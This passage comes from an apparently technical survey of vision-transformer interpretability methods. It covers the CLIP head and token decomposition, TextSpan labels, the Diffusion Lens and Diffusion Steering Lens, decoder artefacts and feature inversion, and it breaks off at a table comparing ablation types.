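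A makes the largest raw contribution, but it does not help separate the classes. Taking the difference between two logits, or subtracting the average over all classes (centring), removes that contribution.

The logit difference measures only how a component separates two chosen classes. Component C helps to rule out the bus but contributes nothing when the comparison is with a horse. In an example by Joseph, who built direct logit attribution by layer and by head into the Prisma library, the ViT began to separate "tabby" and "collie" from "banana" at the eighth layer. Joseph's patching experiment pointed to a single head in layer 11 as the one that distinguishes the tabby from the collie.

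One can also centre contributions over images by subtracting each component's average over a dataset, because a component that adds 3 to the "zebra" logit for every photograph gives no information about any particular one. The choice of corrections can change a study's ranking of components, so a list of "top heads" is hard to interpret without knowing which corrections were used.

### Decomposing CLIP's image vector

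For CLIP, one can delay the choice of classes. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vector itself, before comparing it with any text. Each attention head's output at the class token is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so the split can go down to single positions:

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

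Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the normalised state of token $i$ entering layer $l$, $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$ in head $h$, $W^{l,h}$ is the head's combined value and output matrix, and $P$ is the projection into the space shared with text. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and 257 tokens, so each image has 98,688 such vectors. Summing over tokens gives the contribution of a head, and summing over layers and heads gives the contribution of a position. Because every term lies in the shared space, its dot product with a text embedding measures how far it moves the image towards that text.

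For the final normalisation, Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation during the run, fold the scaling into $P$, and divide what remains equally among the terms. The equal division is a convention, and one could instead use each term's own mean, as in the formula for $d_{c,j}$ above.

### Which layers contribute directly

"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" looks for the layers that matter by replacing contributions with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measuring zero-shot accuracy, which uses text embeddings as the classifier. This kind of mean-ablation changes only the final sum. Later layers still receive the original outputs, so the test measures only direct contributions. The models were OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned images.

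| Model | Original accuracy | All MLP layers averaged | Class token's attention to itself averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% |

Averaging out all the MLP layers at once reduces accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Averaging out every attention layer except the last four also makes little difference, but averaging out those four as well reduces accuracy drastically. Nearly all the direct contributions that distinguish images therefore come from the last four attention layers.

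The MLP layers may still be important. An MLP layer processes every token, but only its output at the class token enters the final sum. Its changes to the patch tokens can reach the class token only through a later attention head, and direct attribution then counts their effect as the head's. The result therefore identifies the last step before the output, but CLIP may have computed what is in the picture earlier.

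### Labelling heads with text

ViT-L/14 has 64 heads in its last four layers. To describe them, Gandelsman's team wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for texts along which a head's output varies most. It starts with a pool of 3,498 image descriptions that ChatGPT generated, such as "A semicircular arch" or "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea", and the head's contributions for many images. It then repeats three steps:

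1. Compute the dot product of every text with every contribution, and pick the text whose values vary most across images.
2. Remove that text's direction from all the contributions.
3. Remove it from all the remaining texts too.

The third step stops the algorithm from picking near-duplicates. Once it has chosen "A photo with the letter V", only the part of "A photo with the letter F" that differs from it still counts. The aim is a set of texts $\mathcal T$ with a high explained variance,

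$$V(\mathcal T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}(c_k - c_{\mathrm{avg}})\big\rVert^2,$$

where $c_k$ is the head's contribution for image $k$ and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal T}$ keeps only the part of a vector that the chosen texts span. Subtracting the average $c_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is centring over images, so a head doesn't get a label for something it adds to every picture.

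For some heads, the top five texts share a clear theme. Counting layers from 0, the texts for head 8 of layer 22 describe photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X. Those for head 1 of the same layer describe an arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere, and those for head 10 of layer 23 describe numbers and groups of people. The texts for other heads have no obvious theme. For example, those for head 4 of layer 21 describe dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no single role, that the pool may lack the right description, or that several heads may have a clear role only in combination.

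In one check, replacing each of the 64 heads' contributions with its projection onto 60 texts, and everything else with its average, gave an accuracy of 72.77%, against 75.25% for the full model. The paper describes this as reducing a 768-dimensional vector to 60 dimensions, which overstates the reduction. A head in ViT-L computes only 64 numbers per token before a fixed matrix expands them, so its output varies in about 64 dimensions. TextSpan projects the texts into that space before choosing among them, so 60 directions cover nearly all of it, almost regardless of what the texts mean. The better evidence is that the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every set size tested, including ten.

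### How well the labels hold up

People assigned the first set of labels by reading short lists of texts. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, turned this into a score and applied it to six CLIP models. ChatGPT proposes a label for a head's top five texts, and GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet each judge whether each text fits the label. The head's score is the number of texts that all three agree fit. The share of heads with a full score of five ranged from 16.7% in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to 32.8% in the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, so most of the heads counted have no consistent label by this standard. These percentages are consistent with counting only the heads in the last four layers.

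Even a third may be an overestimate, since a vague label is easy to satisfy. In the LAION ViT-L/14, head 5 of layer 22 is labeled "Visual" and gets a full score. Its top texts in the 2023 listing include "An image of cheeks" and "Dramatic chiaroscuro photography", and it is hard to think of an image description that "Visual" would exclude. Other labels with full scores include "Descriptions" and "Subjects".

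In that same model, Madasu and colleagues assign the letter, animal, shape and object labels to the same heads in layer 22 as the 2023 paper does. Both studies used TextSpan, so their agreement supports the labels more than the underlying finding. The 2023 paper gives the same five texture descriptions for head 12 of layer 23 in its main table and for head 0 of layer 22 in its full listing. Madasu and colleagues label head 0 of layer 22 "Patterns", which suggests that the full listing has the right position.

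A label that fits five texts could still be irrelevant to what the model does, so Madasu and colleagues also removed heads by setting their attention weights to zero. Later layers respond to this change, so the test measures more than direct contributions. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.22% to 51.70% without the full-score heads and to 65.38% without the low-score heads (those with a score of 0 or 1). This comparison is uneven because the published shares imply ten heads in the first group and four in the second. Removing equal numbers of random heads is a fairer control, and they report that the full-score heads mattered more in that comparison too.

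The pattern has exceptions. In the LAION ViT-B/16, removing the low-score heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more (from 82.82% to 75.38%) than removing the full-score heads did (to 78.91%), even though the shares imply six low-score heads and 13 full-score heads. In the ViT-L/14 models, the differences were often small.

The best support for the labels comes from a more specific test. Madasu's team removed the location heads from a ViT-B/16 and tested it on Country-211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken. Accuracy fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has the same original accuracy of 22.81%, and only one of its full-score heads is labeled "Locations" and two are labeled "Settings", so very few heads can account for the drop.

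Other work supports the same conclusion but doesn't test the same labels. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that Basile and colleagues (2025) also found late heads that respond to letters. In *Head Pursuit* (2025), intervening on a small set of selected heads disrupted image classification by LLaVA, a vision-language model. Those heads are in LLaVA's language model, so the result is weak evidence about specialisation inside a ViT.

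### Removing heads tied to a spurious cue

If a head's label is right, it should be useful for repairing the model. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. CLIP tends to mistake landbirds for waterbirds when the background is water, and waterbirds for landbirds when it is land. The researchers used the TextSpan labels to pick out heads whose labels describe places, then replaced the direct contributions of these heads with their averages. The table gives the model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. For the control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

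| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

In ViT-L/14, removing random heads gave 10 of the 25 points in the best of the random trials. The other 15 points are good evidence that the labels identify heads that carry background information.

The edit lowered accuracy for waterbirds on water slightly in ViT-L/14, from 93.1% to 92.1%, and more in ViT-H/14, from 69.8% to 62.3%. The background was a useful cue in those pictures, and the edit removed that cue as well. The modest gain in ViT-H/14 might mean that the background also reaches the output through heads without a location label, but the experiment doesn't rule out poor labelling as the cause.

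### Contributions by patch

Summing the terms by position instead of by head gives a map of how much each patch position moves the image vector towards a text. Gandelsman's team centred these maps over classes by subtracting the average map over all ImageNet classes, then used them to label pixels as object or background. On ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images with outlined objects, 75.2% of pixels were labelled correctly, with an average overlap (mean IoU) of 54.5%. The best figures among six earlier methods were 70.3% and 47.5%.

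These maps highlight the object, whereas the plain patch readout of CLIP scores the background higher. The results don't conflict, because the two methods send a patch's state to the output by different routes. The patch readout applies the output head to it directly, which CLIP never does. The decomposition passes it through the attention weights and value matrices that carry it to the class token, a route shaped by training.

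Schaffer and colleagues' toy model shows the difference. Its class token holds $\alpha T_i$, the sum of $\alpha E_{i,n}$ over the patches, and its output head divides by $\alpha$. In the three-patch example, the patches therefore contribute 8, 1 and 1 to the total of 10 for every permitted value of $\alpha$, including the negative values that reverse the patch readout. Splitting the class token by patch therefore recovers the evidence even when the patch states give an inverted map.

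The output can also be split by head and position together. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest text for head 13 of layer 22 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches on the tower contributed most to it. As with any reading of late patch tokens, this shows which positions the class token read the information from, but the information may have come from elsewhere in the image.

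### Encoders other than CLIP

An ordinary classifier has no text encoder, and some architectures merge patches or pool them along the way, which makes the sum harder to write down. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, deal with both problems. Their program starts from the final vector and works backwards through the recorded computation, splitting every linear step into its terms and stopping at the first nonlinear one. It then learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. The loss is

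$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda\sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\rVert,$$

averaged over images in the first term. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a minor feature of a component until it looked like the component's main role.

Balasubramanian and colleagues checked the translation on DeiT-B/16, which has its own ImageNet head. They ran TextSpan once with the head's class vectors and once with CLIP's embeddings of the same class names, then compared the top ten classes for each component. On average, 18.5% matched, compared with 8% for a single shared map and about 1% expected for two random lists of ten from 1,000 classes. The mapped labels carry information, but for any one component most of them differ from those given by the model's own head.

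Mean-ablations by Balasubramanian's team also suggest that the concentration of CLIP's direct contributions in its last few layers is not a general property of ViTs. The team replaced the layers' direct contributions with their means, starting from the last layer and working backwards. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy soon dropped to zero. In DeiT, DINO, and two models that restrict attention to parts of the image, Swin and MaxViT, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been ablated. These four models were all trained on ImageNet, and the team concludes that they store useful features redundantly across layers.

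Heads in these models are also harder to label. Many components in the ImageNet models encode the same feature, and no single component of Swin or MaxViT responds strongly to any feature, though groups of components do. The team therefore scores every pair of component and feature instead of labeling each component. For "location", they take texts such as "beach", "forest" and "city" and keep only the part of each component's contribution that lies in the space these texts span. They then measure how well that part correlates with the part of the whole image vector that lies in the same space.

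They used these scores to remove ten location components per model on a regenerated version of Waterbirds. Accuracy in the worst group rose in all six models:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |

The main results don't include a control that removes random components. Given how much removing random components helped CLIP ViT-L/14, some of these gains may have little to do with location.

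### Second-order effects of neurons

Direct contributions give the MLP layers almost no role in CLIP, and the follow-up by the authors of TextSpan shows how misleading that is. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied single neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers. They measured what each neuron adds to the tokens and how much of it later attention heads carry to the output. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, this second-order effect is

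$$\phi_n^l = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_h\;\sum_i \big(p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w_n\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at token $i$ and $w_n$ is the vector it adds when active. The first bracket depends on the image and the second only on the weights. The normalisation in front of each attention layer now has to stay fixed too, as well as the final one.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages reduced accuracy most in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. For layer 9, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. So a single MLP layer can strongly affect accuracy through the heads that follow it, even though averaging out the direct contributions of every MLP layer lowered the OpenCLIP models' accuracy by at most about 3 points. In a larger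 ViT-L/14, the worst drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

Ordinary ablation of the same neurons in ViT-B/32, with all later layers recomputed, left accuracy at 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated neurons. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ because the second-order effect excludes everything that passes through later MLP layers. Some of that may normally counteract the neurons' effect through the attention heads.

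A single neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images, and one direction in the shared space, scaled for each image, can replace it with almost no loss of accuracy. Gandelsman's team described these directions as sums of a few text embeddings. These descriptions rarely fit one concept. For example, the top words for one neuron in layer 9 include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", but also "cirrus".

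They tested the descriptions by using them to generate images that CLIP would misclassify. To get a dog classified as a deer, for instance, they looked for words that share neurons with "deer", had a language model write scenes that combine those words with a dog, and generated pictures of the scenes. For this pair, an average of 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons and 6.3 when they took the words from ordinary ablation effects. The other four pairs of classes gave 5 to 8 successes per 100. The attack is weak, but it beat every alternative they tried on all five pairs, so the descriptions capture something that affects CLIP's classification.

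Neuron activations also locate objects slightly better than direct contributions. Averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons most relevant to a class gave a mean IoU of 59.0% on ImageNet-Segmentation, compared with 58.1% for the patch decomposition. The neuron maps tend to cover more of the object, while direct contributions highlight its most distinctive parts.

The formula for second-order effects still holds the attention weights fixed, so it omits any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. It also omits any effect a neuron has by switching another neuron on or off. A neuron with a small second-order effect may therefore still be important to the model's output.

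## Decoding intermediate states into pictures

Output heads, probes and text decompositions all describe a ViT's states in words that someone has to choose. Few lists of classes or phrases cover details such as the camera angle, the shadows or the arrangement of objects in a photograph of a cup on a table. One could train a probe for each property, but *Decoding Vision Transformers* points out that it's unclear which properties to choose, or how many. The paper instead turns the states into pictures with a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise step by step.

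### The Diffusion Lens in text encoders

The idea comes from text-to-image generators, in which a text encoder turns a prompt into a sequence of vectors and a diffusion model draws a picture from them. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, gave the diffusion model the vectors from an earlier layer of the text encoder. If $h_l$ holds the states of all the prompt's tokens after layer $l$, and $L$ is the last layer, then

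$$\text{normal picture} = \mathrm{Diff}(\mathrm{LN}(h_L)), \qquad \text{Diffusion Lens} = \mathrm{Diff}(\mathrm{LN}(h_l)).$$

This is a logit lens with a diffusion model in place of the output matrix, and it needs no training either. The pictures were meaningless without the final normalisation.

Toker's team applied the lens to every fourth layer of two text encoders and generated pictures for each prompt with four random seeds. Human annotators and GPT-4V answered about 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether the right animal appeared. In the T5 encoder of the generator Deep Floyd, which has 24 layers after the word embeddings, prompts for a single object began to give correct pictures between layers 4 and 16. Objects with a colour took until layers 16 to 20, and pairs of coloured objects until layers 20 to 24. Pictures from earlier layers often contained the right objects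 in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", the picture from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, and only the picture from the last layer showed the cake on the cloud.

These results come mainly from prompts that the full model drew correctly. When the full model failed on simple prompts, an earlier layer had given a correct picture in about 80% of cases. Toker and colleagues count a case if any earlier layer succeeded, so they compare several pictures from earlier layers with only one from the last. Some of the earlier successes may be due to lucky random seeds, so the 80% figure probably overstates how often the encoder represented the right scene in an earlier layer but not in the last.

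### The Diffusion Lens in an image encoder

To use the method on a ViT, one needs a diffusion model that draws from a ViT's output. Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source image generator, has one. Its diffusion model takes the image vector of CLIP ViT-bigG/14, a very large encoder with 48 blocks of 16 heads, and draws a picture that resembles the original photograph. Takatsuki's team, which included Joseph, put earlier states through the same decoder:

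$$\text{picture}_l = \mathrm{Diff}\big(P\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_l)\big),$$

where $x_l$ is the class token after block $l$ and $P$ is CLIP's projection. They used eight images from ImageNet's validation set, so their findings are a first look at one encoder.

The pictures begin to resemble the input only around layer 30. In text encoders, by contrast, *Decoding Vision Transformers* describes the pictures as meaningful from layer 0, and it attributes the contrast to the difference between images and text. (Meaningful is a weaker standard than correct, since Toker's single objects took at least until layer 4.)

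A more specific explanation is that the two lenses give the diffusion model different inputs. The text version passes it all the prompt's tokens, which at layer 0 still contain the words of the prompt. The image version passes only the class token's vector, and the class token first has to collect information from the patches. The ViTs that *Lab Note* tested relied on that token only near the end of the network. The resemblance may therefore appear late because the class token gathers this information late, and the patches could have held a detailed description of the image much earlier.

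Like the logit lens, this lens also depends on early and late states sharing the same coordinates. A class token at layer 20 could contain the cup in a form that Kandinsky's decoder can't use. Training a translator for each layer, as in the tuned lens, and placing it before the diffusion model would help to tell whether the cup is missing or just encoded differently. If the picture from layer 20 still showed no cup, the information probably wasn't there, or at least not in a form that an affine map could recover.

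Decoding single heads gave much worse results. The team decoded each head's output and ranked the pictures by their similarity to the input in the encoder's output space. Even among the six best, few made sense. One head in the last block, L47H14 (layers and heads count from 0), produced a picture of something like a snake. Many components produced nearly the same picture, which didn't resemble the input. The heads' pictures also didn't match those from the residual stream, to which the heads contribute.

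### The Diffusion Steering Lens

The Diffusion Steering Lens (DSL) is the team's replacement for pictures of single components. It exaggerates what one head or MLP layer does and keeps the later components from responding. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the photograph and record the component's output $x$.
2. Run it on an image of Gaussian noise and record the output $x^*$ of the same component, together with the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers.
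3. Replace the component's output with $x_{\mathrm{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*)$, where $\alpha = 100$, and give every later component its output from the noise run.
4. Pass the resulting image vector to Kandinsky's diffusion model and generate a picture in 25 steps.

With $\alpha = 1$, the third step would insert the head's output on the photograph into the noise run. With $\alpha = 100$, it moves the output a hundred times as far in the same direction. Takatsuki's team found that low values gave noisy pictures and values above 10 gave stable ones.

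With DSL, the pictures from the six best heads look much more like the input. Some of these heads are earlier in the network, such as L36H4, whose picture also agrees with those of the residual stream. The team ranked the pictures by similarity for both methods, so the selection doesn't explain why DSL did better than the Diffusion Lens. But the six best of 768 heads don't show what a typical head's picture looks like. In two further experiments, the team compared the DSL pictures with the effects of ablating heads, which is a better test than visual resemblance.

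Ranking by similarity to the photograph also favours heads that encode the main subject. A head that encodes only the number of objects, like L23H10 in Gandelsman's ViT-L/14, might give a picture of three unrelated things, which would be informative but rank low.

### What the steering computes

The paper does not derive what DSL computes, but it can be derived from the additive structure of the residual stream. Here $x$ and $x^*$ are the component's outputs at the class token. Its outputs at the patch tokens can't affect the picture, because the outputs of all later attention layers are held fixed.

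Let $r^*$ be the final state of the class token in the noise run. DSL changes one of the vectors that add up to $r^*$ from $x^*$ to $x^* + \alpha(x-x^*)$ and leaves the others alone, so the new final state is

$$r^* - x^* + x^* + \alpha(x - x^*) = r^* + \alpha d, \qquad d = x - x^*.$$

This assumes that the components before the steered one also have their outputs from the noise run. If their outputs came from the photograph instead, only the first term would change, and that term matters little when $\alpha$ is large.

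The final normalisation explains why, because multiplying the whole vector by a positive number doesn't change its result (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). One can therefore divide everything by $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r^* + \alpha d) = \mathrm{LN}\Big(d + \frac{r^*}{\alpha}\Big) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{LN}(d) \quad \text{as } \alpha \text{ grows}.$$

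At $\alpha = 100$, the noise run's final state is scaled to a hundredth of its size, so DSL is nearly the same as applying the ordinary Diffusion Lens to the difference between the head's output on the photograph and its output on noise.

The $\alpha$ needed depends on the length of $r^*$ relative to $d$. The table gives the cosine similarity between $d$ and the steered final state, assuming that $r^*$ and $d$ are at right angles after mean subtraction. A value of 1 means only $d$ is left.

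| Length of $r^*$ relative to $d$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 20 times | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

This would explain why the picture is noisy at low $\alpha$, where the noise run dominates, and why it barely changes once $\alpha$ is large enough. If heads with recognisable pictures settle at around $\alpha = 10$, their $d$ is probably not much smaller than a fifth of $r^*$. The derivation also implies that heads with a weaker response need a larger $\alpha$, and that for the weakest ones even $\alpha = 100$ leaves much of the noise run in the picture.

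Decoding $\mathrm{LN}(x - x^*)$ directly would test this with little compute. If the pictures match those from DSL, the steered run and the replacement of later outputs are unnecessary, and the improvement over the Diffusion Lens would come almost entirely from subtracting $x^*$.

That subtraction could easily matter so much because a head may add some fixed vector to the stream whatever the input is. If that vector is large, decoding the head's raw output mostly gives a picture of that vector, which could be why so many components gave similar pictures under the Diffusion Lens. Subtracting the head's output on noise removes the fixed part, much as centring does in direct attribution.

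### Size and the choice of noise run

DSL's normalisation removes the size of a head's contribution. If two heads push the class token in the same direction, but one pushes thirty times as hard, they give the same picture at a sufficiently large $\alpha$. A clear picture of a cup therefore shows the direction in which the head writes, but not whether it writes enough to affect the output. Direct contributions keep this information, so it would make sense to report the length of $d$, or its effect on a relevant text score, beside each picture.

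The noise run is also not a fully neutral baseline. One can think of a head's output on a photograph as the sum of a fixed part, a part that it adds to photographs in general, and a part specific to this photograph. Subtracting the output on noise removes only the fixed part, so $d$ still includes what the head adds to every photograph. It also includes the head's response to the noise, with its sign reversed. If the head responds to Gaussian noise as it would to a rough carpet, $d$ will point away from carpets, and the decoder will have to draw the opposite of a carpet, which has no obvious appearance.

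Other baselines would isolate different parts of the head's output. Subtracting the head's average output over many photographs would leave what is specific to this photograph, as in Gandelsman's decomposition. Subtracting its output on a second photograph, say the same table without the cup, would isolate its response to the cup. A minimal check is to repeat DSL with several noise images. If the picture for L36H4 shows a cup with one noise image and a bowl with another, it depends partly on the baseline.

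### Details that come from the decoder

A diffusion model has learned to produce plausible images and will produce one from almost any vector, so sharp edges, natural lighting and a centred subject could come from the model rather than the vector. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, found a similar problem in encoder-decoder language models. They gave the decoder intermediate encoder states, as the Diffusion Lens does. One of their models solved logic formulas by listing variables and truth values, and its decoder listed them in the correct order even when it received random noise. The order came from the decoder, so it gave no information about the encoder.

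Generating several pictures from the same vector helps separate what the vector encodes from what the decoder adds. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) does this for the averaged output of a ViT, using different random noise each time. It treats qualities that all the pictures share as part of the representation, and qualities that vary as absent from it. If the decoder is good, it is fairly safe to conclude that the varying qualities are absent. The shared qualities need another check, because the decoder may add the same details to every picture. For example, if a cup stands on a wooden table in every picture, one should check whether the table also appears in pictures generated from unrelated states.

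One can also feed a decoded picture back into the encoder and measure how close its vector is to the target vector, the one it should depict. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) did this with RCDM, an earlier diffusion decoder, for 200 photographs and the convolutional network ResNet-50. The pictures looked plausible, but their average squared distance from the target vector was 277, compared with 71 for the nearest other photograph in the dataset. A different real photograph therefore usually matched the target vector better than the decoded picture did.

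A decoder can also fail to draw something that the vector contains. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trained diffusion decoders for three image classifiers. One version received the last layer's full feature map, and the other received only the average over all positions. The table gives the share of decoded pictures that the classifier put in the same class as the original photograph.

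| Classifier | Decoder given the full map | Decoder given the average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

These classifiers compute their answer from averaged features, so the average completely determines the class, although Neukirch and colleagues conclude that averaged features are too coarse for studying a model's structure. Yet SwinV2's decoder produced a picture of the same class less than a quarter of the time, so it often failed to show information that the vector contained. Kandinsky's decoder also works from a single vector, so a DSL picture without a cup is weak evidence that the head ignores the cup.

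Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, found a few things that Kandinsky's decoder seems unable to show. The work preceded DSL and used the same encoder and decoder. Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.4 million of the encoder's final vectors, then strengthened one feature at a time in the vector of a standard image. In a random sample of 200 features, a human judged that 88% of the resulting pictures clearly showed the intended change. Some features, which tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts, barely changed the picture even at 7.5 times their highest natural activation.

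### States that no image produces

Daujotas added each feature to the vector of a real image, which keeps the result fairly close to the inputs the decoder was trained on. Even so, one reader who tried the tool reported that strong edits quickly pushed the model far outside its normal range. DSL departs further from those inputs, since at $\alpha = 100$ little remains of any complete image vector. Normalisation gives $d$ the usual scale but doesn't restore the usual combination of features. A finished image vector describes subject, background, lighting and style together, and a single head may supply only one of these, so the decoder has to fill in the rest. *Decoding Vision Transformers* acknowledges that steering may change a representation's content and that the decoder can introduce artefacts.

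Shirahama's team tested what happens when a target vector has no images near it. They used a different decoder, which needs no training on the encoder under study. It uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. At each step, it estimates the finished picture, passes this estimate through the encoder, and adjusts the generation to bring the encoder's output closer to the target vector. For a CLIP encoder and targets taken from real photographs, the generated pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the target. The team then used caption vectors as targets, which CLIP places in a different region of the shared space from image vectors, even when the caption and image match. The average similarity fell to 0.60, or 0.65 after the team shortened the caption vectors to the length of image vectors, and the objects in the captions were at best barely recognisable.

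Shirahama and colleagues take this as a sign that no real images lie near the caption vectors. That reading is reasonable, since the same decoder worked well on real image vectors that they had made 20% longer or shorter. This suggests a simple check for DSL, which is to encode a head's picture again and compare the result with the steered vector. A low similarity would mean that the decoder could not turn the vector into a matching picture. The DSL study measured how similar the pictures were to the input photograph, which does not show whether they match the steered vectors.

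Some of the guided pictures matched the target vector almost exactly but showed a wolf with a broken body, or a grey fox that nobody could recognise. Shirahama's team suggests that the encoder may not have learned these concepts properly. The search may also be exploiting the encoder. Adversarial images, which a network misreads although people see nothing unusual, are also made by following an encoder's gradients. Part of the match could come from similar patterns, which would be weak evidence of what the vector normally represents. Testing the pictures with a second, unrelated encoder would help detect this.

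### Encoders without a ready-made decoder

DSL works on ViT-bigG/14 because someone had already trained a diffusion model on that encoder's output. An ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier has no such diffusion model. Balasubramanian's maps from other encoders into CLIP's space might let one use Kandinsky's decoder instead, but one would have to fit them to the exact CLIP version Kandinsky uses, and any error in the map would also appear in the picture.

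The alternative is to train a decoder. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) introduced one, RCDM, for encoders that learn from unlabelled images. Researchers usually train these encoders with an extra network, the projector, and discard it afterwards. RCDM's pictures showed that the encoder's output retains information about changes such as cropping and recolouring that the projector's output lacks. FeatInv's decoders, which add a trainable branch to a frozen diffusion model, each took 45 to 60 hours to train on two graphics cards. Each covers only the last layer of one classifier, so a layer-by-layer study of a ViT would need a dozen or more decoders.

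In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) reconstruct images without diffusion. They train networks to run parts of the model backwards, from a layer's output to its input, and chain these networks together to get back to the pixels. For ViT-B/16, they reconstructed photographs from all the tokens after the last block. The reconstructions kept the layout, the shapes and much of the fine detail. When they recoloured an object, such as making a stop sign green, the reconstruction showed the new colour. The ViT classified 60% of these reconstructions correctly, compared with 84% of those made from its initial patch embeddings.

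The final tokens of a ViT classifier therefore still hold enough information to reconstruct the photograph, even though the model was trained only to predict a class label. This is consistent with the idea that the early pictures from ViT-bigG/14 are blank more because the class token is empty than because the network lacks visual information, but the models and decoders differ too much for a direct comparison. Like a linear probe, a trained inverse network can recover information that the model never uses. There is some evidence that the ViT does use colour, because its accuracy fell on recoloured images.

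Inverse networks introduce their own artefacts. They are trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of all plausible answers, so uncertain regions turn blurry or grey. They also learn which things usually occur together. When Rathjens and colleagues applied the method to DETR, a transformer that locates objects, reconstructions from its later stages added a suit to a man with a tie. The researchers attribute the suit to associations DETR had learned, but the inverse network was trained on the same kind of photographs and could have added the suit itself.

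Other recent work decodes complete image features into pictures. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compare SigLIP with its successor SigLIP2 and find that encoders trained on image-based tasks keep much more of the image than encoders trained only to match images with text. They also change colours in the reconstruction by rotating the features. *un²CLIP* (2025) decodes CLIP's image vectors to explain individual wrong answers, assuming that a detail missing from the picture is also missing from the vector. FeatInv's results for averaged features show that this assumption doesn't always hold.

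Among these methods, only DSL isolates the direct contribution of a single head. Shirahama's guided decoder could in principle be applied to a head, since it accepts any part of a network as its target, and the team has also run it on a ViT. It would search for images that make the head produce the same output, which would show what the head responds to, whereas DSL shows the picture that a decoder of finished image vectors makes from the head's output. The guided decoder took about two and a half hours to produce one picture on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, covering all 768 heads of ViT-bigG/14 for a single photograph would take about 78 days, and longer if the larger encoder slowed each step.

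## What ablation measures, and why it can differ from a readout

A class score or picture decoded from an attention head's output can disagree with the effect of ablating that head even when both are correct. What the attention head writes can reach the output head directly, or it can change what later components write. The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing output, because later layers still need some vector as input.

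### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Suppose a head adds 6 to one entry of the class token when the photograph shows a zebra and 4 when it shows a horse, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. The table shows how the common kinds of ablation change that entry for a zebra photograph.

| Ablation | Replacement | Change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | also removes the part that is the same for every image |
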